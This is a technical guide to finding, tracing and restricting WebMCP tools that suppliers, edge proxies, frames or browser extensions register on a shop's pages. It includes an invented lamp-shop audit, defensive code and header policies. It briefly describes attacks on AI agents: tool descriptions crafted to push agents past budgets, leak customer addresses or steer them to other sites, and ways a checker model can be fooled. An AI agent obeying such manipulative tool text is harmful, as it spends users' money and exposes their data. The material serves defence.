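News coverage up to early December 2026 includes warnings and demonstrations but no documented attack through a WebMCP tool on a live site. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets ranged from Claude for Chrome to an agent's stored memory. In November, the developer gramli built a fake electronics shop in *WebMCP Attack Lab*, with ten tools and no real customers. Some of the tools had descriptions meant to push an agent past its user's budget.

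Server-side MCP has a longer record. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) refers to a series of real-world security incidents involving MCP servers. These incidents matter to any site that passes its server's tools to visitors through a bridge, because a fault or an attack on the server can then reach the site's pages.

WebMCP's clean record is weak evidence that the tools are safe. OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare put the interface into live products only in the summer of 2026, and Gardner of Blend Commerce described use as very low. An attacker has little to gain from tools that hardly any agents call. Quieter attacks would also be easy to miss. If a misled agent sent a customer's address to an advertiser and then completed the order, neither the customer nor the shop would have an obvious reason to investigate.

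## How can a site find every tool on its pages and who registered it?

A site owner can find most of the tools on a site by listing everyone who can put code on its pages, searching the HTML that visitors receive, and then opening the pages in a browser that supports WebMCP. Finding out who wrote each tool takes longer because the common scanners and browser panels don't show the author. But a developer can look up which script registered a tool, because Chrome records it.

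### List the suppliers

The list of suppliers comes first because some of them leave nothing in the site's own code for a developer to find.

| Possible supplier | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Platform | Its changelog and developer documentation |
| Theme | The theme's files, and any platform scripts it loads |
| Plugins and apps | The installed list, including any that staff stopped using but never removed |
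| Tag manager | Every published tag, including code that someone pasted in |
| Edge proxy | The dashboard settings, and any programs that run at the edge |
| Embedded frames | The page's `iframe` tags, especially those with `allow="tools"` |
| MCP server | The server's reply to a `tools/list` request |

No single person is likely to have a login for all of these. For instance, the web team may never have seen the Cloudflare dashboard, and marketing staff may run the tag manager.

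The list should include every outside script, even those that seem unrelated to agents. Keak, which sells website testing, advertises in *A/B Test Your WebMCP Tools* that it can deliver tools through the script its customers already have on their sites. A shop that installed the script to compare two headlines could later get tools from it without adding a new tag.

### Search the HTML that visitors receive

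Rowe gives Cloudflare customers a quick check, which is to download a page with the command-line program `curl` and search it for "webmcp". A slightly wider search also covers other suppliers:

```
curl -s https://shop.example/ |
  grep -Ein 'webmcp|modelContext|toolname|allow="tools"'
```

Searching for "webmcp" finds the tag for Cloudflare's bridge script. It would also have found the script that nekuda noticed on Shopify's shops in July, whose address contained the word, if the tag was in the HTML. "modelContext" finds tools that a script in the HTML itself registers, under the interface's current or old name. "toolname" finds form tools, including any that an edge proxy has labelled. The last term finds frames that have permission to offer tools.

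A match often shows who supplies tools but not how many they add. For example, if Cloudflare's tag lists the `mcp-server-client` pack, the page could have one proxied tool or forty.

A search with no matches is weak evidence that a page has no tools. `curl` downloads the page but doesn't run its scripts, and most tools don't exist until a script runs. If a page loads a tag manager, which loads a chat company's file, which registers a tool, the page's HTML may contain none of the four search terms. Lumar, which makes website auditing software, reads tools from the running page for this reason, according to its *WebMCP* page. Its software also leaves a site out of its WebMCP results if it detects no tools there, so a missing entry doesn't confirm that the site has none.

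### Read the live list

The easiest way to see a page's tools is to open the WebMCP panel under the Application tab in Chrome's developer tools. Google's *Debug WebMCP tools* explains that the panel lists the tools on the open tab, with their names and descriptions as an agent sees them, and logs each call with the agent's input and the result. When the panel arrived in Chrome 149, developers had to turn on two browser settings to use it, `#devtools-webmcp-support` and `#enable-webmcp-testing`, according to Google's *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 149)*.

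The panel's documentation doesn't mention any way to see who registered a tool. Chrome's debugging protocol, which lets other programs inspect and control the browser, defines a record for each tool (Chromium, 2026). The record has no field for an author, but it includes the frame the tool belongs to and, where available, a stack trace from when the tool was registered. For a form tool, the record can also identify the form and show whether it submits automatically.

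Puppeteer, Google's library for controlling Chrome from a script, reads these records. Google (2026) shows in the library's source code that Puppeteer takes the first entry in the stack trace and reports its file, line and column as the tool's location. This short program prints the location of every tool a page adds:

```js
import puppeteer from 'puppeteer';

const chrome = await puppeteer.launch({
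  args: ['--enable-features=WebMCP']
});
const tab = await chrome.newPage();

tab.webmcp.on('toolsadded', ({ tools }) => {
  for (const tool of tools) {
    console.log(tool.frame.url(), tool.name,
      tool.location?.url ?? 'no script recorded');
  }
});

await tab.goto('https://shop.example/');
await new Promise(done => setTimeout(done, 15000));
await chrome.close();
```

This requires Chrome 151 or later, according to Puppeteer's *WebMCP* guide. The program waits fifteen seconds to include tools that register late. It doesn't call any tools, so it is safe to run on a live site.

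The owner should save each tool's full definition as well as its name. `getTools()` is a better source for annotations than Chromium's record, which leaves out `consequentialHint`.

### Repeat the search as a customer would

A tool list describes one page in one state. Cloudflare's *WebMCP* page illustrates this with a demonstration hotel site. The home page has three tools, for looking up amenities, searching locations and viewing a hotel. A tool for filtering results appears after a search for Paris, and the booking tools appear later. An auditor who checked only the home page would miss `complete_booking`, the tool with the most serious effect.

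For a shop, a reasonable minimum is to check the home page, search results, a product page, the cart, the checkout and the order history, because tools can vary by page. Shopify, for example, registers a different set at checkout. The auditor should check these pages signed out and signed in to a test account, with an empty cart and with items in it.

The auditor should also move between pages by clicking links, because opening each address separately would miss any tool left over from a previous view. Cookie banners can also affect which tools appear, because many sites hold back outside scripts until the visitor accepts cookies.

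Even two identical visits can give different results. Keak advertises tests of different tool names, descriptions and input schemas, so one visitor's agent might see a tool called `find_products` while another's sees `search_shop`. Loading the page several times may reveal both, but checking the supplier's settings is more reliable.

An empty tool list can have several causes. storekit tells developers who find no tools to check whether the browser supports WebMCP, whether the page has finished loading, and whether they are on storekit's own ordering address. Its tools don't appear on kiosk screens or pages inside apps. An auditor should therefore first try the same browser on a page known to have tools.

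### What each instrument can miss

The following table compares the instruments. The last column gives the most useful clue each one offers about where a tool came from.

| Instrument | Shows | Can miss | Best clue to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `curl` search | Tags and form attributes in one page's HTML | Anything a script adds later | The address in a script tag |
| Lighthouse | Tools registered by script or form on the page tested | Other pages and later states | None documented |
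| Chrome's WebMCP panel | The open tab's tools and the calls agents make | Pages the auditor doesn't open | Whether a called tool came from a script or a form |
| Puppeteer | Tools added or removed during a scripted visit | States the script doesn't reach | The registering file, line and column |
| Browser Run | Live tools in one of Cloudflare's remote browsers | Frames and pop-ups, in one of its two modes | Possibly the registering file, through the same debugging protocol |
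| Ora's scanner | Tools on one entry page, with the time each took to register | Other pages, frames and later changes | Whether a tool came from a script or a form |

Lighthouse is convenient because many web teams already run it. Google's *Registered WebMCP tools* describes the Lighthouse check as informational, so a page can't fail it for having an unexpected tool. The sample advice in Google's documentation still uses the old `navigator.modelContext`.

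Browser Run offers a Lab session, which runs an experimental version of Chrome, and Kitesurf, a browser with its own version of WebMCP. A Lab session is the better choice for an audit because Kitesurf doesn't report tools from frames or pop-ups to outside programs. Kitesurf also ignores the permission that controls whether a frame may offer tools, so it is a poor way to check that a shop has blocked an advertiser's frame.

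In a published scan, Ora, a company that rates websites on how well agents can use them, gave its own site full marks for trust (Ora, 2026). The checks behind that score covered annotations and signs of prompt injection but not who wrote the tools, so a site could score equally well with tools its owner doesn't know about.

#### Tools that only the scanner can see

Ora's scans also show that a live test can report tools that visitors don't have. On 28 August, Ora (2026) found two tools on the Dedalus Labs site, `scan_images_c2pa` and `inspect_image_c2pa`, which have the same names as Cloudflare's image tools. But the page had no origin trial token, so an ordinary visitor's browser wouldn't have had either tool. The scanner found them because it supplied its own substitute for the browser interface.

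Ora found the same two tools on three more sites that day, and the token was missing there too. Their operators may well have turned on Cloudflare's preview without realising they also needed a token.

Puppeteer and Browser Run can mislead an auditor in the same way, because both enable WebMCP automatically. To see which tools customers get, the auditor needs to open the site in an ordinary copy of Chrome with default settings. Tools that appear only in the test browser still belong in the inventory, because they would all become active if someone added a token or Chrome enabled WebMCP for every site.

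Scanners also need to wait for tools to register. In the scans, the image tools took about 0.1 seconds to register on one site and 1.7 seconds on Dedalus Labs' site, so a scanner that stopped after one second would have missed them there.

### Four ways to trace a tool to its author

Each of these methods can give a wrong answer, so at least two are worth using for any tool that spends money, changes an account or asks for personal data.

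#### Compare the edge's response with the origin server's

An owner with access to the origin server can download the same page twice, once through the edge proxy and once directly:

```
curl -s https://shop.example/ > edge.html
curl -s --resolve shop.example:443:203.0.113.10 \
  https://shop.example/ > origin.html
diff edge.html origin.html
```

The second command sends the request to the origin server's address, which is made up here. If a tag for `/.webmcp/bridge.js` appears only in the first file, the edge proxy added it. Requesting the script itself both ways is another good test, since the origin server won't normally have a copy.

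Many origin servers accept connections only from the edge proxy, so the owner may have to run the second command from inside the company's network. Pages also change between requests, for example in their security codes or rotating offers, and the auditor has to ignore those differences. Shopify merchants can't use this method because Shopify runs the server.

The comparison also identifies only the company that inserted the script. It can't distinguish Cloudflare's image tools from the shop's proxied ones, because the same bridge registers both.

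#### Turn off one supplier at a time

On a test copy of the site, the auditor can turn off a supplier's code, reload the page and see which tools disappear. This works even when the code is unreadable, and it gives strong evidence that the supplier was responsible for those tools being there.

The test copy has to pass through the same edge proxy as the live site, and some suppliers' scripts work only on the live address. Shopify documents no way to turn off its standard tools on Liquid shops, so a merchant can't test them this way.

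Checking only tool names can also mislead the auditor. Suppose an advertiser's script registers a tool named `checkout` before the shop's own script does. When the auditor turns off the advertiser's script, the shop's registration succeeds, so the list still contains `checkout`. Unless the auditor compares the full definitions, the advertiser's script will seem not to have registered the tool.

#### Log the call stack at registration

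Puppeteer's location is the quickest way to do this in a test browser. A developer can get similar information in other browsers by adding a script at the top of the page, before any script that might register a tool:

```js
if (document.modelContext) {
  const register = document.modelContext.registerTool;
  document.modelContext.registerTool = function (tool, options) {
    console.log(tool.name, new Error().stack);
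    return register.call(this, tool, options);
  };
}
```

This code replaces `registerTool()` with a version that prints the tool's name and a stack trace, then registers the tool as usual. Cloudflare's bridge loads as a module, which browsers run after reading the page, so an ordinary script at the top will run before it.

The two versions don't work well together because Puppeteer reports only the first entry in the trace, so it would give the logging script as the location of every tool. Any supplier's script that wraps `registerTool()` would have the same effect. Puppeteer also keeps the full trace, but its developers mark that field as internal, so it could change without notice.

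Bundles, pasted snippets and bridge scripts can hide the author from a trace, and form tools may have no trace. A hostile script could also defeat this log, since Lee and colleagues point out that scripts in the same page can easily fake both stack traces and `document.currentScript`, the browser's record of which script is running. Chrome's own trace is probably harder to tamper with than one from the page.

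#### Match the definition to the supplier's documentation

The auditor can search a supplier's documentation for the tool's name and description, which is often the fastest method for tools that appear on many sites. The description of `scan_images_c2pa` was identical in Ora's *cuvo.co WebMCP audit* (2026), Ora's *aifoc.us WebMCP audit* (2026) and the Dedalus Labs scan. Three unrelated sites are unlikely to have written the same description independently, and Rowe's announcement describes a tool with that name.

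But documentation goes out of date. In August, Shopify listed a tool called `search_shop_policies_and_faqs`. By late November, the reference page listed `ask_business` instead, so a merchant with only the August list could not have used it to identify the new tool. A developer reported a similar problem with Shopify's MCP server in the forum post *Storefront MCP search_shop_catalog returning "Tool not found"*. The server had a new name for its search tool and an additional tool, but the documentation still listed the old set.

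A matching name also doesn't prove who registered the tool, because any script can copy a definition from public documentation. And a private MCP server may have no documentation to compare against.

Ora's *vaanzari.com WebMCP audit* (2026) shows how much an auditor can learn from the clues in tool definitions. It found 37 tools on the home page of a sari shop, including Cloudflare's image tools and several that handle customer support tickets. The page also had both a `search-sarees` and a `search_sarees`, and both a `get-saree` and a `get_saree`.

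The tool names follow two styles, which suggests that the tools came from two sources. The shop's developers may have written one set for the page, while Cloudflare's bridge copied the other from the shop's MCP server. But one developer could also have changed style halfway through. The scan doesn't show which happened, but a stack trace would show whether the bridge registered one of the sets.

### A worked inventory

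In this invented example, a lamp shop runs its own website behind Cloudflare, and a contractor runs an MCP server for the shop's support staff. The shop also uses a tag manager and shows customer reviews in a frame. The shop's developer knows of three tools, all written in-house.

The developer starts with `curl` and finds Cloudflare's bridge tag, with both packs listed. The developer then uses Puppeteer and finds four tools on the home page, six on a product page, and nine on the same product page after signing in to a test account. The MCP server lists the three extra tools, including `issue_refund`, only for signed-in users.

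Puppeteer traces three tools to the shop's own file, `app.js`, and six to the bridge. Two of those six have the same names as Cloudflare's image tools. The other four match the MCP server's reply to `tools/list`, and they disappear from the test site when the developer turns off the Site MCP Server pack. The contractor confirms writing those four. The tag manager and the review frame add no tools.

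The trace can't show who turned the service on, so the developer asks everyone with access to the Cloudflare account. The operations manager had enabled it in October to help customers' agents find products, and left both packs on.

To find out what each tool does, the developer reads its code and calls it from the test account, with the payment system in test mode. This is the finished inventory:

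| Name | Effect | Data requested | Registering code | Author | Who enabled it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_lamps` | Returns products | Search text | `app.js` | Shop's developer | Shop's developer | Keep |
| `check_bulb_fit` | Returns whether a bulb fits a lamp | Lamp, bulb, email address | `app.js` | Shop's developer | Shop's developer | Keep, but stop asking for the email address |
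| `add_to_basket` | Changes the basket | Product, quantity | `app.js` | Shop's developer | Shop's developer | Keep |
| `scan_images_c2pa` | Reads records attached to the page's images | Maximum number of images | Bridge | Cloudflare | Operations manager | Turn off, as the shop's photos have no such records |
| `inspect_image_c2pa` | Reads one image's record | Image address | Bridge | Cloudflare | Operations manager | Turn off for the same reason |
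| `stock_by_branch` | Returns stock levels | Product, town | Bridge | Contractor | Operations manager | Keep |
| `order_status` | Returns an order's progress | Order number | Bridge | Contractor | Operations manager | Keep, as the server checks whose order it is |
| `create_return_label` | Creates a label and charges the shop for postage | Order number | Bridge | Contractor | Operations manager | Remove until the shop sets a limit |
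| `issue_refund` | Sends money to the customer's card | Order number, amount, reason | Bridge | Contractor | Operations manager | Remove immediately |

The refund tool worked from an ordinary customer's account because the MCP server accepted the website's login and never checked whether the caller worked for the shop. The contractor has to fix the server as well, because a customer could still send it the same request directly after the tool is taken off the page.

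One of the developer's own tools also needed correcting. `check_bulb_fit` had an email address field because the developer had copied the fields from a contact form, and nobody had noticed that the tool didn't need it.

It's easier to decide whom to call when the registering code, the author and the person who enabled the tool have separate columns. The bridge registered six tools, but Cloudflare wrote only two of them. The operations manager enabled `issue_refund` without knowing it existed, and the contractor wrote it without expecting customers' agents to use it. If the developer hadn't been able to identify a tool's author, the right entry would have been "unknown", and that would have been a good reason to remove the tool until someone could explain it.

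#### The tenth tool

A week later, a customer complains that an agent used the shop's `find_coupon` tool and applied a code that didn't work. The tool isn't in the inventory, and the developer can't find it on any page.

A tool on a site's pages may have come from a browser extension. An extension with permission to change those pages can run its own script there and register a tool under the site's web origin. It can also rewrite the description of a genuine tool or remove a form tool. If the agent is itself an extension, which the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft allows, its maker can add or hide tools before the list reaches the model.

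These changes happen only in that customer's browser, so no scan of the site will reveal them. An auditor's own extensions can also add tools that customers don't have, so an audit should use a fresh browser profile with no extensions.

The developer asks the customer to open the same page with extensions turned off. `find_coupon` disappears, and the customer remembers installing a discount finder.

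## How can a site block or limit tools it did not write?

The lamp shop can't stop a customer's browser extension from adding `find_coupon`, but it can remove the tools that its suppliers put on its pages. The cleanest way is to turn a tool off at the supplier. The browser's controls are less precise, and most of them also disable the shop's own tools or break other features. The shop's server also needs its own checks, because a customer can send it a refund request without using any tool.

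### Turn the tool off at the supplier

In Cloudflare's dashboard, an administrator can turn off WebMCP for a whole domain or turn off a single pack. The lamp shop can remove the two image tools by turning off the Content Credentials pack. The Site MCP Server pack is harder to limit because one switch controls all four of the contractor's tools, and the shop wants to keep `stock_by_branch` and `order_status`.

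The shop could keep those two tools by giving the bridge a different address. Rowe describes `/mcp` as only the default, so the contractor could set up a second address, such as `/mcp-customers`, that offers just those two. Staff would keep using `/mcp` with the full set. The contractor would still have to fix `/mcp`, since any script on the page could send it a refund request directly.

Any administrator of the Cloudflare account can undo these changes. The changes should take effect with the next page Cloudflare delivers, so a customer with a page already open may keep the old tools until they reload it.

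Shopify merchants have less choice. A Hydrogen developer can turn the tools off, but Shopify documents no way to do this for Liquid shops. Search Engine Journal noted in August that Shopify's documentation didn't address whether merchants could turn off individual tools or edit their descriptions.

A site owner can always remove a plugin or third-party script entirely. That is fine for a forgotten analytics tag, but not for a chat window that customers use every day. If the chat company puts its window and its tools in one file, the owner needs the company to provide a separate setting for the tools.

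Speek describes no customer setting in Fastly's proof of concept, but a site could use its own script to limit the form tools that the proof of concept creates. Deleting a form's `toolname` attribute removes the form from the tool list. Deleting only `toolautosubmit` should keep the tool but require the visitor to press Submit. The air-freight company could delete `toolautosubmit` from its cargo booking form only.

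### Forbid tools on a page

A site can forbid tools on a page by sending this header with it:

```
Permissions-Policy: tools=()
```

The empty brackets mean no web origin may use the feature there. According to Chrome for Developers, the policy covers tools registered by scripts and tools created from form attributes. It is therefore more useful against Fastly's method than any rule about scripts, because the browser can turn a labelled form into a tool without a script.

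The header suits pages that should never have tools, such as a staff administration page or a checkout that nobody has audited yet. On other pages it is a drastic step, because it blocks the shop's search tool along with an advertiser's. It may also disable a shopping assistant built into the page. *Permission policy enforcement*, part of the WPT test suite that browser makers share, checks that a frame without permission fails when it tries to register, list or call tools. The same attempts should fail on a page without permission.

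These failures can break features that have nothing to do with agents. Suppose the shop's script waits for `registerTool()` to finish before setting up the search box, and doesn't handle errors. Once the header is in place, the script will stop at the failed registration and customers will have no search box. A developer should try the header on a test copy of the site first.

The header can also fail to apply on sites that change their content without loading a new page. If a customer opens the home page of such a site and clicks through to the checkout, the home page's policy stays in force, so a header sent only with the checkout's address has no effect on that visit.

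Frames from other web origins are easier to control, because they can't offer tools unless the shop adds `allow="tools"` to the frame. The permission applies to a particular origin. In one WPT test, a frame registers a tool with permission and then moves to a page from an origin the permission doesn't cover. The browser must stop the new page from registering a tool, so a supplier can't pass its permission to another company by redirecting the frame.

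Whoever controls the site's headers can undo the policy, which may be the developer, the hosting company or the edge proxy. Merchants on hosted platforms often can't set headers. Speek's proposed service would check that a page's headers allow WebMCP, so the supplier adding the tools could also be able to remove the ban.

#### Two switches to avoid

Not signing up for the browser trial does not reliably block tools. Microsoft's registration page for the trial describes third-party tokens, which companies can insert by script into other people's sites, so a supplier could bring its own token. Some agents also use browsers that need no token, as the Dedalus Labs scan showed.

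The other unreliable switch is the header `Origin-Agent-Cluster: ?0`, which loosens the browser's separation between related addresses. In August, Chrome for Developers (2026) documented that this header disabled WebMCP, but the October version no longer includes that rule. Even in August it was a poor choice, because a site had to weaken that separation to block WebMCP.

#### A list of approved names

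A shop that wants to keep its own tools can filter the rest with a script of its own. This one works like the logging script used in the audit and has to run before any supplier's code:

```js
if (document.modelContext) {
  const approved = new Set(['search_lamps', 'add_to_basket']);
  const register = document.modelContext.registerTool;
  document.modelContext.registerTool = function (tool, options) {
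    if (!approved.has(tool.name)) {
      return Promise.reject(new Error('Tool not approved'));
    }
    return register.call(this, tool, options);
  };
}
```

The filter would catch a tool that a supplier added in a routine update. It wouldn't catch one that used an approved name, and it has no effect on form tools or frames. A hostile script can restore the original `registerTool()` with one line of code, so the filter is mainly useful against accidents.

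### Choose which other sites can see a tool

An owner might take `exposedTo` for a list of companies that may add tools to a page. It is actually a list of other web origins that may find and call one particular tool, and the tool's author sets it during registration:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool(orderStatus, {
  exposedTo: ['https://chat.example']
});
```

If the lamp shop's support chat runs in a frame from `chat.example`, this setting lets the chat look up a customer's order. Without it, pages and frames from other origins can't see the tool. Chrome for Developers (2026) explains that the list also applies when the shop's page sits in a frame on `chat.example`. It advises owners to share a read-only tool only with sites they would give the same data to directly.

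The shop can use `exposedTo` to limit its own tools, but not a supplier's. A reviews script in the shop's page sets its own `exposedTo` list, so it could share its tools with a frame from the reviews company. At the W3C meeting in April, Farolino asked whether a page should be able to restrict the list set by a frame inside it. Weiss saw no immediate use for this but wanted to keep it possible.

`exposedTo` also doesn't hide a tool from the browser's agents. At the same meeting, Hofmann was still worried that hostile pages could steer agents towards a bank's tools, and wanted tools in frames to be hidden by default from both the surrounding page and the agent. Farolino replied that an attacker could do the same thing by tricking the user into taking the same actions. Weiss suggested showing tools to agents but not to other origins, which is how Chrome works by default.

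Companies have asked for a way to choose which agents can use their tools. In February, Alex Nahas described a business that wanted its own browser extension to use its internal tools but had to keep them from the browser's built-in agent, perhaps for legal reasons. According to W3C's minutes, Farolino doubted that anyone could enforce such a restriction among scripts in the same page, because "it is all first-party script". Reilly Grant asked whether the setting belonged in the policies that companies use to manage their employees' browsers. That seems the better place for it, though it would not help a public shop whose customers manage their own browsers.

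### Control which scripts can run

A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a header that limits what a page may load and run. With this policy, the browser runs script files from the shop's own address and refuses those from anywhere else:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self'
```

It would stop a tag that loads code from `ads.example`, along with any tools in that code. It wouldn't stop Cloudflare's bridge, because the browser requests `/.webmcp/bridge.js` from the shop's address and so treats it as the shop's own file.

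#### Nonces and the bridge

Stricter policies use a nonce, a random value that the server creates for each response. The server puts the nonce in the header and in every script tag it approves, and the browser blocks script tags without it. The bridge tag in Rowe's example has no nonce, so a policy based only on nonces would block it.

Small differences in the policy change the result. The table applies the browser's CSP rules to the bridge tag as Rowe printed it and to a file, hosted at its supplier's address, that an approved tag manager adds to the page while it runs.

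| Allowed by `script-src` | Cloudflare's bridge | Supplier's file from the tag manager |
|---|---|---|
| `'self'` | Runs | Doesn't run |
| `https://shop.example/assets/` | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |
| `'nonce-k7Qz'` | Doesn't run | Runs only if the tag manager copies the nonce |
| `'nonce-k7Qz' 'self'` | Runs | Runs only if the tag manager copies the nonce |
| `'nonce-k7Qz' 'strict-dynamic'` | Doesn't run | Runs |

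The folder rule in the second row is a simple way to keep out the bridge if the shop stores all its own scripts in `/assets/`. The policy in the last row may be less strict than an owner expects, because `'strict-dynamic'` lets an approved script add others without separate approval. A shop that approves its tag manager under this rule therefore also approves whatever the marketing team later puts in it.

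#### Who controls the header

An edge proxy handles both the header and the page, so it can bypass any of these policies. It can copy the nonce to its own tag or rewrite the header to allow its script. Moving the policy into the page's HTML doesn't help, because the proxy can edit that too. Speek mentions security headers among the things Fastly already handles in transit.

The proxy's operator may have a good reason to do this, since a customer who turns on WebMCP presumably wants it to work and would complain if the shop's own policy silently blocked it. But someone may turn on the service without realising that it has loosened a rule the web team relies on. Agentpedia, an online guide to AI tools, suggests trying Cloudflare's service on a test address and checking the CSP before using it on a live site. The owner can also request the page both through the proxy and directly from the origin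 server, as in the audit, and compare the headers.

A CSP is therefore a good control on suppliers whose scripts load from elsewhere, but an edge proxy can bypass it. If the shop can't trust its proxy not to do this, it has to change the proxy's settings or switch to another provider.

#### What a script policy leaves open

CSP can keep a script off the page but can't limit which functions an approved script calls. If the shop allows a review widget to run, the widget can also register tools. Blocking the widget would prevent this, but the shop would lose its reviews.

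The policy also lists only what is allowed and can't list exceptions. A Shopify merchant who wanted to block only the WebMCP script that nekuda noticed would have to list every other script that the platform, theme and apps use. An app update that added a file could then break part of the shop.

Another part of the policy, `connect-src`, can reduce the damage from a bad tool that does run. With `connect-src 'self'`, the browser would stop the tool's code from posting a customer's address to `ads.example` in the background. The code could still send the address by navigating the tab to a URL that contained it, but the customer would be more likely to notice.

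### Fix a script to one version

An integrity hash lets an owner approve one exact version of a file. The owner computes a hash of the file and adds it to the script tag:

```html
<script src="https://reviews.example/widget-2.4.1.js"
        integrity="sha384-…" crossorigin="anonymous"></script>
```

The browser computes the hash again when it downloads the script, and does not run the script if a single character has changed. This would stop someone who broke into the review company's server from adding a tool to version 2.4.1.

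The same rule would stop the review company from fixing a bug in that file. If the company always serves its latest code from `widget.js`, the hash will no longer match after the next update and the reviews will disappear from the shop. Hashes therefore suit suppliers that give each version its own address and leave old versions unchanged.

Fixing a script to one version works particularly poorly for WebMCP scripts, because browsers keep changing the interface. If Chrome phases out text arguments as planned, a shop using an older version may have to approve a new one just to keep its tools working.

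The shop doesn't write the tag for Cloudflare's bridge, and Cloudflare could change both the tag and the file. Even if neither changed, the MCP server could later send the bridge different tools, and the hash wouldn't reveal the change because it covers only the file.

### Check every action on the server

A tool call usually reaches the shop's server as an ordinary web request with the customer's cookies. The server can't reliably detect whether the customer pressed a button, an agent called a tool or a hostile script sent the request itself, so it should apply the same rules to all three.

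The input schema and annotations can't enforce these limits. A schema can require an order number to be text, but the server has to check whether order 1042 belongs to the customer asking about it. Chrome for Developers' *Build your user's agentic workflows with WebMCP tools* (2026) advises developers to check permissions and exact identifiers in the application's own code.

TanStack AI, a toolkit for building AI features into websites, handles the same problem more strictly. If a developer using it marks a tool as needing the user's approval, the toolkit doesn't register that tool with WebMCP. TanStack's *WebMCP Tools* explains that WebMCP's annotations can't enforce the approval step.

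#### Permission at the /mcp address

The lamp shop's `/mcp` address let any logged-in customer issue refunds. The simpler of the contractor's two reasonable fixes is to make `/mcp` accept only staff access tokens and serve customers from the separate address with two tools.

If both groups must share an address, the server has to check the caller's role both when it lists the tools and when it receives a call. It should omit `issue_refund` from the list it sends to a customer's browser and refuse any call to that tool from a customer. If it checked only when listing the tools, an agent wouldn't find `issue_refund` in the list, but a person who already knew the name could still call it.

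#### Requests from other websites

In cross-site request forgery, another website makes the customer's browser send a request to the shop and relies on the browser to attach the customer's cookies. Shops commonly defend against this with the `SameSite` setting on the login cookie, which keeps the cookie out of most requests from other sites. They can also check the `Origin` header, which identifies the web origin that sent the request.

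An MCP server built for staff may have neither defence. It didn't need them if it relied on access tokens, which browsers don't attach to requests automatically as they do cookies. If someone later changes the server to accept cookies, it needs both defences. It should also reject requests that don't use the JSON content type, which Rowe's bridge sends and an ordinary form on another site can't.

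Many sites add a secret value to their own pages and require it in each request. Rowe's example doesn't send this value, so a server that requires it would reject the bridge's calls. A developer might exempt `/mcp` from the requirement to get the tools working, which would make the `Origin` check essential.

None of this stops a hostile script in the shop's own page. Its requests have the same origin and cookies as the bridge's, so the server also needs to limit what a signed-in customer can do.

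#### Limits and repeated requests

The lamp shop pays for postage every time `create_return_label` runs, so an agent that never received a reply might run it several times and charge the shop for each one. The server could allow one label for each item in the order, which would be enough for any honest customer.

Chrome for Developers also recommends an idempotency key, a unique value attached to each intended action. If the agent repeats a request with the same key, the server recognises the duplicate and doesn't create another label. Someone could still request fifty labels with fifty keys, so the shop needs the limit too.

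The contractor can remove any check in the MCP server, accidentally or deliberately. The shop could therefore set a maximum refund in its payment system, which the contractor can't access.

#### Fresh confirmation for payments

Chrome for Developers recommends tying approval of an important action to the exact plan, with a short time limit, and cancelling the approval after any edit. For example, a customer's approval to buy one lamp wouldn't cover other items added to the basket ten minutes later.

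The lamp shop's server could store the items, the total, the delivery address and a five-minute expiry time. When an order arrives, the server would compare it with the stored copy. If an agent had added a second lamp in the meantime, the server would refuse the order and ask the customer again.

Where the customer confirms also matters, because a script or an agent can press a "Confirm" button on the page as easily as a person can. A confirmation in the bank's app is much harder to fake, especially if the app shows the amount and the shop's name. Asking for one at every stock check would annoy customers, so the shop should save it for payments and similarly serious changes.

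WebMCP's draft specification has included a function called `requestUserInteraction()`, which lets a tool pause and ask the user for input. The tool's author decides whether to call it, so the shop can use it in its own tools but can't make a supplier's tool use it.

### What agent makers can do

Agent makers can stop some harmful calls before they reach the shop. Chrome advises them to restrict an agent to the web origins its task requires. An agent shopping for a lamp doesn't need the customer's bank site, so with this limit a malicious tool description couldn't send it there. The limit doesn't help the agent choose between tools on the shop's own page.

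Chrome also advises agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` label clearly indicates otherwise. The assumption is sensible, but the exception leaves the decision to the tool's author. The delivery company's `check_slots` held every slot it looked up, yet its `readOnlyHint` label would have exempted it. agent-browser, a program that lets agents control a browser, is stricter and doesn't let a page's labels bypass its confirmation policy. Its documentation also warns that filtering by domain doesn't prevent a page from giving a false description of what a tool does.

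Some of Chrome's other suggestions rely on language models. One is a critic, a second model that compares a planned call with the user's request before the call runs. The critic normally isn't given the untrusted text that may have misled the main agent, so it should be harder to fool than the description checker that Lee and colleagues defeated. But it receives the tool's name and the data in the call, so a plausible name could still mislead it.

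#### ChatGPT's approvals

According to OpenAI's help page for site tools, ChatGPT reviews the tool and the information the tool would receive before each call. It asks for confirmation immediately before sending sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the site or the task. Instructions from a website don't count as the user's approval.

If a tool requests information from outside the current page, ChatGPT prompts the user to verify the request. This is the right check for the customer who told an agent about a pregnant sister, because it gives them a chance to question why a gift search needs that information.

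OpenAI gives no figures for how often these reviews catch a bad call. ChatGPT explains where the information will go, but it can't see what the tool does with it afterward, because a tool's entry doesn't include its code. No prompt can remove this limit. ChatGPT may truthfully tell a customer that it is sending their address to the shop, even if the tool's code then passes the address on to an advertiser.

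Users can turn off site tools in ChatGPT's browser settings, under Permissions. ChatGPT can still use the site by clicking and typing. A shop has no equivalent setting for its visitors' agents. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists extensions among the browser's features, so extensions may still be a source of unexpected tools in that browser.

The shop can't count on every agent having such checks. Shopify asks developers to have their agents sign requests with Web Bot Auth, which lets a site verify an automated visitor's identity. It also asks that agents not work around a tool by operating the page's controls. Shopify doesn't document what happens to an agent that ignores these instructions.

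### Which control works on which supplier

This table assumes that the owner wants to stop a supplier's tools or limit the harm they can do.

| Control | Platform | Edge proxy | Third-party script | Frame from another origin | Visitor's extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's setting | Available for Hydrogen, but not documented for Liquid | Cloudflare offers one for the domain and each pack | Varies, but the owner can remove the script | Varies, but the owner can remove the frame | Only the visitor can change it |
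| `tools` Permissions Policy | Works if the owner can set headers, but blocks the shop's tools too | Works unless the proxy changes the header | Works, but blocks the shop's tools too | Blocks tools by default | Works unless the extension removes the header |
| List of approved names | Stops unexpected names if it runs first | Stops unexpected names, but not form tools | Stops accidents, but not a hostile script | No effect | Easy to bypass |
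| `exposedTo` | Doesn't stop registration | Doesn't stop registration | Doesn't stop registration | Limits which of the shop's tools the frame can see | Doesn't stop registration |
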